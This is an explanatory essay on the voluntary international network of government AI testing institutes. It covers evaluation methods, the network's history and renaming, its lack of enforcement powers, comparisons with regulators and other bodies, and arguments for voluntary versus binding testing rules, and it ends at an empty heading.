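# Sharing AI safety tests through a voluntary network: the platform model and its limits

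## Who tests advanced AI and how governments began to share their methods

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES, or the Network) is a group of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union that test advanced AI models and compare their methods. It began work in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Membership is voluntary, and members share test methods, tools and findings. The Network cannot stop a release, punish anyone or make a company hand over a model. This kind of arrangement can be called a platform, and the Network is the main example in AI safety.

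### What a test looks like

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. In an invented example from a test of hacking skill, the evaluator sets up three computers on an isolated network and leaves a file containing a random string of characters on one of them. The model gets a command line on another machine and one instruction, which is to find the string and report it. It may issue up to fifty commands. The model scans the network, finds a program with a known flaw, uses it to get onto the right machine, opens the file and returns the string. A short script compares the answer with the original string and records 1 for an exact match and 0 for anything else.

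One success is weak evidence, because the same model with the same prompt behaves differently from run to run. So the evaluator repeats the item ten times. Suppose the model finds the string in four of the runs. The score is 40 percent, though with so few runs the underlying success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 17 and 69 percent. If the evaluator then allows two hundred commands instead of fifty and the model succeeds eight times out of ten, the same model's score has doubled. Evaluators call it elicitation when they adjust prompts, tools and settings until a test shows what a model can really do. Two competent testers who elicit differently will report different numbers for the same model, which is a large part of why anyone would want to share methods.

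A developer (a company that builds advanced models) can run all of this itself, and the large ones do. But the developer then picks the test items, sets the limit at fifty commands or at two hundred, and decides which scores to publish, and it has a product to sell. A government that has to judge whether a model endangers its hospitals would want scores from someone else. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few* (2026), Rebecca Finlay, who heads the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on responsible AI, compares making policy without verified measurements to regulating road safety without speed limits or crash tests.

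Some developers have welcomed outside testers, at least in principle. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) quotes Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who called third-party testing "a really important part of the AI ecosystem". Outside testers' results can also reach a wider audience than a company's own. In April 2026 the British government's institute evaluated Anthropic's model Claude Mythos and showed that it could exploit security weaknesses. According to *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (Reuters, 2026), the responsible British minister told reporters that many other countries then wanted to learn from the institute's work.

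### The first safety institutes

The government bodies that test advanced AI are generally called safety institutes, although several no longer have "safety" in their names. This type of institute originated in Britain, where the government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September, and turned it into the AI Safety Institute in November. The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024.

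*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats these three as one type because of the features they shared. All were technical government bodies with a mandate for the safety of advanced AI and no regulatory powers. They left AI in schools or courtrooms to other agencies. Their work centred on evaluations, but they also did research, worked on standards, and connected governments, companies and scientists. Their resources differed widely. The British institute had around £100 million and dozens of researchers, while the American one had $10 million for 2024/2025 and about a dozen staff. The EU's AI Office, which dates from the same period, also evaluates models but has legal powers over the market.

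Without such powers, an institute can test a model before release only if the developer agrees. The American institute gained access in August 2024 through memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic, which Jackson notes were not legally binding. The British institute also works under agreements, and its access depends on third parties as well. In September 2026, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the British institute unless US authorities had reviewed them first, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. In October, Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, announced that the institute would keep its access. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that, when asked how long this would last, he said a country relying on others' technology has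 to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

Araujo and colleagues collect other criticisms of the first institutes. Critics said the institutes specialised too narrowly and neglected matters such as bias or national competitiveness, duplicated the work of existing standards bodies, and were too close to industry to be impartial. The last complaint has some force, because a tester who needs a company's permission to test again next year has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

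### From Bletchley to San Francisco

International cooperation on AI testing began at the AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The governments there signed a declaration that the most capable general-purpose models posed the most serious risks, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology. They also accepted a role in testing the next generation of models. In April 2024, the UK and the US agreed to develop tests together.

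On 21 May 2024, at a second summit, in Seoul, a larger group said it wanted to do the same. The UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) lists the signatories as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The UK government presented the agreement as a commitment to launch an international network of publicly backed institutes. The statement itself sets out intentions, which Digital Policy Alert, a service that tracks digital regulation, summarises as sharing resources and data, improving research methods and developing international standards.

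The network itself came into being in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Mission Statement* (2024) is barely more than a page long and sets out four areas of work:

- research on the risks and capabilities of advanced AI;
- common best practices for testing, which "may include" joint testing exercises (several institutes running the same tests on the same models);
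- shared approaches to guidance, such as how to interpret test results;
- inclusion, meaning that members share information and tools with countries at all levels of development.

The commitments are soft. Members "plan" and "intend", and they set the four priorities "in line with our mandates". Each priority is also qualified. Members will share research results and results from domestic evaluations "as appropriate", and they will seek common ways of interpreting tests and share tools with the rest of the world "where appropriate". In practice each member decides what is appropriate, since the statement gives that decision to nobody else. If one institute finds that a model gives real help with a chemical weapon, the statement does not specify whether the other nine hear of it, how soon, or in how much detail. It also contains no timetable, budget or procedure for admitting or removing a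 member.

There are decent reasons for some of this vagueness. An institute that tests a model under an agreement with its developer may not be free to share what it learned, and "in line with our mandates" allows a body with legal powers, such as the EU's AI Office, to sign the same text as bodies with none. But the vagueness also means that nobody could show a breach, because a member that judged it appropriate to share nothing would still be keeping its commitment.

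### Ten members

The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Germany and Italy, which had signed in Seoul, did not join under their own names. Kenya joined without having signed. Neither China nor India is a member. Some of the ten had little to contribute at first. The Australian government, for example, did not plan to establish its own institute until the first half of 2026, which may be why the founders wrote of "government mandated offices" as well as institutes.

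Some secondary accounts put the network's membership at more than 25, but official pages from December 2025, February 2026 and July 2026 all list the same ten members. This is a guess, but the larger figure might come from confusion with Bletchley, where nearly 30 governments agreed to establish a scientific network to monitor advances in AI, as The Logic reported at the time.

### The name without "safety"

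In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside the AI research conference NeurIPS, where the Network took its present name and the UK became its coordinator. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, first reported the new name, citing a draft document that referred to a "re-focus" of priorities. The British and American institutes had already dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 the American institute's partner body of some 280 companies, universities and other organisations dropped the word too. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes that change as part of a continuing shift under President Trump.

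Britain and South Korea explained the change in neutral terms. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* says the science of measurement has to keep pace with the technology. MLex's *Global AI safety group rebranding reflects changing focus, South Korea says* reports that the head of South Korea's institute similarly described a realignment of priorities amid rapid advances in AI. The American explanation was more political. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), from NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, says the United States takes part to advance technical practices that "promote innovation, reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

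Direct public criticism of the new name is hard to find. *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025), published a few weeks earlier on the international law blog Opinio Juris, comes closest. It accuses the UK of turning sharply away from AI safety during 2025, in line with the new American priorities, and asks whether the earlier British policy had been a castle made of sand. The criticism is also relevant to the Network, because the UK had led or co-led many of its activities.

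The change affected the language much more than the subject matter of the tests. The founders' 2024 statement repeatedly mentions risk. The British announcement of December 2025 never uses the word, and "safety" appears in it only as part of the old name. Its themes are trust, adoption, jobs and growth. But when members discussed in 2026 which test details to withhold, their examples were still chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear hazards and cyberattacks.

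### Agreement on principles, and what came after

The renamed Network published its first list of agreed points in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out eight of them, which the hacking item above helps illustrate. The evaluator should state the test's purpose beforehand and use it to decide whether to measure the model's best performance or what it does in ordinary use. Other people should be able to repeat the test from the published method. Someone should read the transcripts in case the model obtained the string through a fault in the setup. The report should describe each evaluation separately, include an estimate of uncertainty for the 40 percent figure, and open with findings that a non-specialist can follow. The evaluator should also consider whether results hold across languages and cultures, because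 a safeguard that works in English may fail in Swahili.

Little of this is controversial, which is presumably why ten governments could agree on it. They left five harder questions open. One is whether an evaluation should always rest on a "risk model", a theory of how the measured ability could lead to real harm. The others are what a tester with little money and time should do first, which information testers should share and which they should keep back, how flexible a report template should be, and how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and surroundings, rather than the bare model. NIST called the agreement "preliminary" and placed it within automated evaluation, a narrower field than the British title suggests.

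Members were due to meet next at the India AI Impact Summit to agree priorities. The next published results came from a meeting in Seoul in July 2026, held alongside the International Conference on Machine Learning. There the Network presented its first best practice document, written for third-party evaluators (testers independent of the developer). Three institutes also each wrote an essay on one of the five open questions: Singapore's on testing systems, Canada's on what to share, and France's on priorities. The essays do not settle these questions for the Network, because each is the work of a single institute. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) promises further best practices after Seoul, with particular attention to AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps on their own.

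No further meeting or joint decision of the Network appears to have become public between then and mid-November 2026. Members have kept making bilateral agreements, which tend to be more specific than the mission statement. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* allows for staff exchanges between the two countries' institutes. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reproduces a renewed British-Canadian partnership of October 2026, which provides for sensitive reporting through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries. At least some members, then, want to share their most sensitive findings with fewer than all ten members.

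Other governments have asked for something stronger. *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026) reports that in September 2026 twenty countries, including Canada and Germany, called on UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification, and that President Trump rejected global control of AI in his speech to the General Assembly the same day. On 9 November President Macron gathered governments and companies in Paris, where the signatories of a "Paris Call" promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), they intend to build it on existing mechanisms and the Network's work, and to collect non-sensitive test results in a public repository. The first list of signatories, published in NTV's *Bazı ülkeler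 ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, and the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Of these countries, only Canada and France belong to the Network. The UK, which coordinates the Network, took part in the meeting but was not on that list.

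## What makes a network a platform and not a regulator

A platform is defined by voluntary sharing without any power to compel or punish, but other institutions fit parts of that description. A formal standards body is mostly voluntary too, for example, and a regulator may well publish its test methods. Five questions help to tell them apart:

1. Who may join?
2. What do members contribute?
3. Is contributing a duty?
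4. Who decides what follows from a finding?
5. What happens to a member who refuses?

### The Network as the standard case

Adan, Guest and Araujo (2024) found in *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* no formal procedure for judging who was eligible to join the Network or for making decisions. They thought the Network was better understood as a gathering of separate bodies than as a body in its own right.

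Members voluntarily contribute methods, staff time and software. *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, mentions two testing toolkits that members had already built, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Project Moonshot. The study describes a network with no leader, in which members decide by consensus or by opting in. The UK has since become coordinator, but that role gives it no authority over the other nine members.

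Suppose the Canadian, Japanese and Singaporean institutes all run the hacking test described earlier on a new model, and the model succeeds eight times out of ten in each institute's test. The institutes can compare their results and, if their agreements with the developer allow it, publish them. But the Network has no say in whether the model goes on sale, which is up to the developer and any government that has a law against it. If a fourth institute ran the same test and kept its score to itself, the others could only complain or share less with it in future.

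The strongest penalty a platform can impose is to withhold the benefits of membership. This hurts an institute that relies on others' methods, but it is very different from a fine, and it has little effect on developers, which are not members. Adan and colleagues suggest that companies share information with the British and American governments partly because they are based in those countries and the governments can put pressure on them. The Network, they point out, has no equivalent leverage.

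The table compares typical cases. Individual institutions vary, especially in the last column.

| | Who may join | What members contribute | Is it a duty? | Who decides what follows | If someone refuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform | Whoever the members accept | Tests, tools, protocols, findings | No | Each member for itself | Loses goodwill, perhaps access |
| Regulator | Nobody joins; the law covers companies in its market | Whatever the law requires | Yes | The regulator, subject to the courts | Orders and fines |
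| Formal standards body | Usually national standards organisations | Drafts, comments, votes | Mostly no | Members vote on a text; others choose whether to use it | The text can pass without them |
| Treaty organisation | States that ratify the treaty | Reports, money, sometimes access for inspectors | Yes, under international law | Bodies that the treaty sets up | Whatever the treaty provides, such as loss of voting rights |
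| Industry association | Companies in the sector | Fees, expertise, sometimes data | Fees only, as a rule | The companies | Can lose membership |

Regulators and treaty organisations differ clearly from a platform because both rest on legal duties. Standards bodies are more like platforms. Most standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are voluntary, and its members cannot fine anyone. But ISO formally adopts its standards as texts, which a hospital can write into a purchasing contract and a court can then interpret. The Network's eight agreed points on evaluation have no such status. Adan and colleagues say the Network is not a standard-setting body, though they hope that agreement among its members will feed into formal standards.

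An industry association can resemble the Network even more closely. The Frontier Model Forum, through which several large developers exchange safety information, also cannot stop a release. But unlike the Network's members, the Forum's members sell the models whose risks they discuss, so their findings are open to the same doubt as a developer's test of its own product. The Forum can fairly be called a platform for developers, but not an independent one.

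### A partner that can also issue fines

The European Union takes part in the Network through its AI Office, which is a regulator. The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* calls the Office an outlier, with the broadest scope of all the institutes and the only regulatory powers. According to the centre, the Commission designed the Office to enforce the EU's AI Act and later gave it the duties of a safety institute.

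The Act lets the Office demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and evaluate those models itself. The Commission, which includes the Office, can require a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission can also fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

It is unclear whether the AI Office can keep what it learns as a partner separate from what it uses as an enforcer. For example, the South Korean institute might tell a Network meeting, with an AI Office official present, that a model sold in Europe scored twice as high as its developer had reported once testers let it run for longer. The official could not fine the developer based on that remark, because the Commission has to build its own case and hear the company first. But she could request documents from the developer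 the following week, and she would now know which ones to ask for.

The Office can keep the evidence separate, but keeping what it learns from that evidence separate is much harder. The Act's confidentiality rules do not fully solve this, because they oblige the Commission to protect trade secrets from disclosure, not to refrain from acting on them.

The problem has some partial remedies. The Office could send people to the Network who do no enforcement work, and bar them from passing on anything about named models. That would tie up scarce experts, since CSIS reported in 2024 that the Office's safety unit would have only about 50 staff. Members could agree to limit the use of shared findings to the purpose for which they were shared, but the founding statement sets no such condition. Or they could share methods freely and keep results about named models to smaller groups. The Centre for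 Future Generations went further and suggested leaving enforcement to the AI Office and giving risk assessment to a new scientific institution, perhaps as part of a proposed European laboratory modelled on the particle physics centre CERN.

It is uncertain how much the double role matters in practice. The centre expected it to make trust between the Office and AI companies harder to build. Adan and colleagues thought that companies might prefer separate deals with individual institutes over sharing with the whole Network, in part because of the Office's authority. Both predictions date from 2024, two years before the power to fine began, and neither included an example of a company withholding something for this reason. Still, the incentive to withhold is clear enough, and it has become stronger since August.

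The Network's methods can also end up in law. CSIS noted in 2024 that the AI Office had to draw up codes of practice for developers of the most advanced models, most of them American, and might use the Network's work if it was mature enough. CSIS saw this as a good reason for the United States to take part. A test that ten members adopted voluntarily could then become part of what a regulator expects of developers. The Network would still be a platform, because the Commission would decide under EU law whether the test counted. But that distinction might matter little to a developer that had helped the Network believing nothing binding would result.

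### Ministers and a secretariat in Southeast Asia

The ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) is set up much more like an international organisation. ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, adopted the network's founding declaration at its summit in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. According to CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management*, participation is voluntary and non-binding, and the network's functions include sharing knowledge, coordinating research and supporting national and regional safeguards. Ministers decide how the network will operate and be funded.

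The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) describes plans for a Governing Council of senior officials to set strategic direction and a dedicated secretariat to oversee operations. The Star's *Asean AI safety network secretariat to be based in KL* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the region's digital ministers endorsed the declaration and Malaysia's digital minister announced that the secretariat would be in Kuala Lumpur.

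The published plans do not make the ASEAN AI Safety Network a regulator. Its Governing Council is to direct the network's work, but nothing in the plans lets it direct a government or a company. MyDIGITAL's *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a statement from the Malaysian agency that ran the preparatory study, gives the network a supporting role beneath ASEAN's existing committees of digital officials. All ASEAN states may take part, whatever their level of technical development, and there is no known provision for penalising a state that ignores a recommendation.

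ASEAN can also make binding commitments when its members want to. In *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (Kao, 2026), Secretary-General Kao Kim Hourn said in Shanghai that ASEAN had finished negotiating a legally binding agreement on the digital economy, due for signature in November 2026, which includes cooperation on AI. In the same speech, he presented the safety network as a way to institutionalise principles and carry out a regional roadmap. The governments thus chose to make the digital economy agreement binding and the AI safety network voluntary.

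That choice could become less clear-cut. Under the Hanoi Declaration, member states are to promote "policy harmonisation" on AI with the ASEAN network's support, according to The Star's *Asean Digital Ministers' Meeting adopts Hanoi Declaration on digital cooperation* (2026). If governments later write the ASEAN network's guidance into national law, it will have helped shape binding rules, much as the Network might through the AI Office. Each government would still hold the power to enforce them.

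ASEAN AI SAFE has not shared much yet, which is a better reason to hesitate over calling it a platform. Its stated purposes are mostly training, preparing for regulation and general cooperation, with little about testing models. The preparation has also been slow. Ministers backed the project in January 2025, and in July 2026 Kao still said that ASEAN would formally establish the network "within this year". The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which had no secretariat or budget to negotiate, held its first meeting six months after the Seoul statement. The comparison is a little unfair, since several of that network's members already had working institutes, but some of ASEAN's delay probably comes from building the institution before it has any work to do.

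### Software that anyone can download

An open-source test library is a collection of evaluations, with the code to run them, that anyone may download and modify. Using it is voluntary and requires no approval from a government or committee. It might seem to be the purest example of a platform under a literal reading of the definition.

But a library's users have no obligations to each other. Suppose a tester in Nairobi downloads the hacking test, translates it into Swahili and finds that the model's safeguards no longer work. She may post the result, send it to the developer or do nothing. Downloading the test doesn't connect her with a tester in Seoul who tried the same thing a month earlier. In the Network, the two would at least have colleagues who meet, and an ongoing reason to ask why their results differ.

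It therefore makes more sense to treat a library as something a platform shares. But if several institutes maintain a library together, review each other's tests and send back results, they have a platform, whether or not anybody signs a founding statement. A platform depends on identifiable participants who send back contributions and can question each other's work.

Unlike membership, free software can reach places where diplomacy has stalled. Testers in China and India, for instance, can run the tools that the Network's members publish.

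### The Paris Declaration

The Paris Call of 9 November 2026, published in full in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), combines a platform with something that sounds much stricter. The signatories agree to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format, and the planned repository "could" hold protocols for red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), benchmarking tools, risk assessments and stress-test results. Platforms typically share findings with everybody in this way, on terms that each participant can interpret for itself.

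The declaration also commits its signatories to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards". Competent national authorities establish or recognise these standards and are to oversee compliance with the help of independent evaluators. Developers promise to disclose the capabilities, limits and known risks of their models, and to have mechanisms for shutting a model down, including during training and internal use.

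The declaration creates no regulatory authority of its own. If a signatory broke a safety standard, only a national regulator acting under national law could respond. The company already had to obey any such law, and without one it may have little to comply with. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement specified neither a timetable nor a system of sanctions. The promise on outside testing is also weak, since developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate" and in line with existing arrangements.

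The words "or recognized" may matter more than "strict", because a national authority could recognise a best practice that the Network had published. A developer that signed in Paris would then have promised to follow it. Breaking that promise would carry no penalty in itself, but the breach would be public and fairly easy to describe, unlike a breach of the Network's own commitments. The repository is a plan for a platform, and the compliance clause is a political promise that depends on regulators elsewhere.

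The Dutch government's list of signatories, published a day after the meeting, is longer than the first one to appear. It contains nine states:

- Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.

It also contains nine companies:

- Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The United States, China, India, Germany and the European Union as a body did not sign the declaration. Among developers, Google, Meta, Amazon, xAI and all Chinese companies are missing. Of the Network's ten members, only Canada, France, Japan and the UK signed. The declaration does not show who declined and who was never asked, and it remains open to new supporters.

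The absence of the United States weakens the compliance clause in particular. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have promised to follow standards under the oversight of national authorities, but their own government has not signed. The repository depends less on the US government, because a company can publish its findings even if its government has not signed. But without Google or Meta, the repository would have large gaps for anyone comparing leading models.

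US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States and China would use talks in Shenzhen in November to find ways of warning each other about safety problems and sharing test methods, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). If the two governments agreed only to exchange methods, they would create a platform with two members.

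### Who should run it

A platform needs someone to arrange meetings, keep records and chase late contributions. In 2024 the Network had no secretariat, and Adan and colleagues found that the British and American institutes and other agencies of their governments were doing most of this work. *Safer together*, an essay from the same period on the OECD's AI policy website, draws on a report by the think tank The Future Society and compares three possible arrangements.

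With a rotating secretariat, member countries take turns running it, as with the G7 presidency. This spreads the work and stops one country from setting the agenda permanently. It is also likely to be slow, because each handover loses contacts and experience, and a new host may bring new priorities. With ten members and one-year terms, each country would be in charge once a decade. The burden would also be uneven. CSIS put the staff of the more established institutes at roughly 20 to 30 people in 2024, so a secretariat of five would take between a sixth and a quarter of an institute's staff. A country without an institute would have to hire people.

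A permanent secretariat in one country is probably the fastest option, because its staff stay and can use an existing institute's offices and contacts. It is cheap for everyone except the host, but a host that pays may expect its own priorities to come first, and other members may suspect this even when it is not true. The Network now has something close to this arrangement, with the UK as coordinator. The American request in September 2026 that developers withhold new models from the British institute showed that a coordinator is also in a weak position to press another member when it depends on companies in that member's territory.

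An international organisation such as the OECD or the UN could host the secretariat instead. *Safer together* lists solid advantages, including diplomatic protections, contact with countries that have no safety institute, and contributions in proportion to national income. But procedures are slower, a broad membership may dilute the focus on the most advanced models, and companies may find it harder to share anything sensitive. The UN's first government-level dialogue on AI governance met in July 2026, and governments are due to reconvene a year later, a long gap for anyone maintaining a test. Neutrality also depends on the host, since Kenya and Singapore belong to the Network but not to the OECD.

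Tiered membership can go with any of these arrangements. Adan and colleagues proposed three levels:

- core members, with established institutes, would vote, lead working groups and see all shared resources;
- associate members, whose work on AI safety was just beginning, would join working groups and see some of the resources, without a vote;
- observers, such as companies, universities and other governments, would contribute to particular projects.

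A small core can decide more quickly and protect sensitive material better, and it would bear most of the cost. It would also be less neutral, because the countries with well-funded institutes would make decisions for the rest. A CSIS paper, written with financial support from Microsoft, openly accepted this and argued that members who invest more should have a greater say. It also suggested that applicants should first show they can contribute. Under the proposal by Adan and colleagues, core members would have responsibilities, and a member that neglected them could presumably drop a level. This would be stricter than anything the Network does now, but the penalty would be a loss of privileges, so the Network would remain a platform.

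Tiers might also allow the Network to include China. Adan and colleagues suggested associate status for the Chinese government, or observer status for some research institutions there, so that members could work with them on common problems without sharing everything. It is unclear whether Beijing would accept a lower rank. VOA reported that when the United States and nine partners, five of them Network members, signed a declaration on AI supply chains in November 2026, a Chinese spokesperson objected to "closed, exclusive groupings".

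For the secretariat, Adan and colleagues preferred permanent posts for the countries with the most developed institutes, probably the UK and the US, and one to three rotating posts for other members. This would preserve experience and give smaller members a turn. But it assumes that the two countries will keep working well together, and *Safer together* had already warned that political shifts could end cooperation between institutes. After the dispute of September 2026, a small permanent staff from four or five countries, with a shared budget, looks safer, even if it takes longer to set up.

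## The argument for coordination without binding rules

A law can compel a developer to do what a platform can only ask for. Anyone who prefers a platform, or wants to start with one, therefore has to explain what voluntary sharing can achieve. The usual explanation rests on four premises:

1. Good tests are expensive to build and cheap to copy, so institutes save effort by sharing them.
2. Methods of evaluation change too fast for anyone to fix them in law.
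3. Governments and companies join more readily, and disclose more, when nobody can punish them for what they reveal.
4. Agreement on methods needs no enforcement, because each member gains from using the methods that the others use.

### Building a test once

Before anyone can run the hacking test described earlier, somebody has to design a network with a flaw of the right difficulty, confirm that a skilled person can exploit it, write the scoring script and read through trial runs for faults. Suppose this takes one specialist six months, while another institute needs half a month to install and check the finished test. Ten institutes working separately would spend 60 months of work on ten similar tests. If one institute built the test and the other nine copied it, the total would be 10.5 months.

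In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) made a similar argument a year before the Network began work. They proposed a consortium of developers and third-party evaluators, partly because evaluators were allocating their effort badly and had trouble sharing what they knew. Their list of third-party evaluators of large-scale risks, which they did not claim was complete, had only six names. They also thought a central body would simplify contacts, and the arithmetic supports this. Ten institutes would need 45 separate arrangements if each dealt with every other, but only ten if each dealt with a hub. In *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance*, Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report that participants in an Oxford workshop also saw a network as a way to coordinate the institutes' work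 internationally.

Because tests are easy to copy, every institute is tempted to wait for another to build them. This probably matters less than it would among companies, because an institute learns how to test largely by building tests, and it may need test items in its own language anyway.

Shared mistakes are a bigger worry. If all ten institutes use the same test and it has a blind spot, their matching results look like strong confirmation even though they all contain the same error. Running the test more often doesn't help, because repetition reduces only random variation.

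The institutes can reduce this risk by building more than one test and sharing them all. Suppose each test has a 30 percent chance of missing a dangerous ability, perhaps because its isolated network looks nothing like a real hospital's. With the same building and copying times as before, the trade-off is as follows:

| Separately built tests | Total effort if all ten institutes run every test | Chance that every test misses the ability |
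|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.5 months | 30% |
| 2 | 21 months | 9% |
| 3 | 31.5 months | 2.7% |

Even three tests take only about half of the 60 months the institutes would spend working alone. But the last column assumes that the tests fail independently, which is too optimistic because people who read the same papers and worry about the same dangers tend to overlook the same things. In 2023, Gruetzemacher and colleagues thought that the third-party evaluators working with the leading developers were focusing only on extreme risks and neglecting other large-scale ones.

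Sharing tests saves effort, and institutes would be wise to put some of that effort into building a second and third test. But a platform cannot order anyone to build them, so variety in tests depends on some institute wanting to do work that looks like duplication to its own finance ministry.

### Keeping up with the models

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it came into force in August 2024. The original proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose models, and legislators had to add them before it passed because the technology had changed. If they had also written a hacking test into the law, with a limit of fifty commands, developers might still be running it today on models whose full abilities can only be measured with two hundred commands.

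Even a rule based on a single number can go out of date. Some governments scrutinize models whose training used more than a set amount of computation. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that GPT-4 took about 10,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2, and that another increase of that size was possible by 2030. He supports such thresholds but expects regulators to keep raising them.

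It doesn't follow that governments should avoid legislating. A law can require developers to test without naming the test, and the EU has such a law. Under the AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The Act contains no list of those protocols. More detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter promise that their evaluations will have three qualities:

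- Internal validity means that the result is scientifically sound for the test itself. The hacking test would lack it if the model could find the string through a fault in the setup.
- External validity means that the result is a fair guide to what the model does outside the test. A network of three computers may be a poor guide to a hospital with three thousand.
- Reproducibility means that other people can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

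The signatories also promise elicitation that is at least state of the art and that matches what a realistic attacker could manage. They must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is at least as safe as a comparable one or they have looked for such evaluators and found none. These requirements would not need rewriting if the hacking test were replaced. A developer can choose not to sign the Code, but it must still evaluate its model and satisfy the Commission in some other way.

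The framework in Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) explains why the objection works. It describes legal arrangements along three dimensions: obligation (how far the parties are bound), precision (how exactly the rules define what they must do), and delegation (how far someone else has the authority to interpret and apply the rules). "Soft" law is weak on at least one of these. The AI Act is strong on obligation and delegation but imprecise about which tests to use. The Network's eight agreed points are weak on obligation and delegation, and also fairly general. Fast-changing methods are a reason to keep a rule imprecise, but not to make it optional.

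Open wording, however, means that somebody must later decide whether fifty commands is state-of-the-art elicitation that year. A developer and an enforcement official may disagree, and neither is likely to have tried the test on a dozen models. People who run such tests every week are better placed to decide, and they can change their answer in a few months. A legal duty to test would therefore give a platform more to do.

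### What people reveal when nobody can punish them

Abbott and Snidal give several reasons why governments choose soft law. It is easier to negotiate, it restricts a state's freedom to act less, and it lets the parties learn when they are unsure what they are agreeing to. All of these reasons apply to AI testing and help explain how ten governments with quite different policies could join the same network.

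Companies seem to respond the same way. Meta publicly refused to sign the EU's Code of Practice in 2025, but in September 2026 it signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The absence of penalties can't fully explain this, though, because neither Meta nor Google has joined the Paris Call, which also has no penalties. And a company that joins only after the organisers have removed every obligation may not add much.

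The claim that people disclose more without the threat of punishment is harder to assess. Suppose a developer that reports a flaw to a platform gets help fixing it, and that this help is a benefit of 2. Reporting a minor flaw is embarrassing, a harm of 1, while reporting a severe one delays the launch, a harm of 10. The developer reports the minor flaw for a net gain of 1 and stays quiet about the severe one, because reporting it would mean a net loss of 8. If other developers behave similarly, the platform fills up with honest reports of minor flaws, which looks much like openness to an outsider.

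Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, made a related objection at the Network's own first meeting in November 2024. Several developers had by then published plans promising stricter safety measures as their models became more capable. According to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Amodei told the meeting that "we absolutely have to make the testing mandatory", because otherwise nothing verified that companies were following those plans. The center is an advocacy group that wanted the same thing, but the words are Amodei's. It is also unusual for the head of a company to ask for a duty that would fall on his own business. (A sceptic might add that an established company can afford compliance better than its smaller rivals can.)

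Defenders of voluntary disclosure can reply that compulsory disclosure also misses information. An authority can demand documents only if it has some idea of what to ask for, and an engineer who expects a memo to lead to a fine may decide not to write it.

That is a good argument against punishing developers for the flaws they report, but a law could instead punish them only for hiding flaws. In the example, reporting the severe flaw leaves the developer 8 worse off than staying silent. If investigators discover half of all concealed flaws, the fine for concealment must exceed 16 to make reporting the better choice.

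### Two small games

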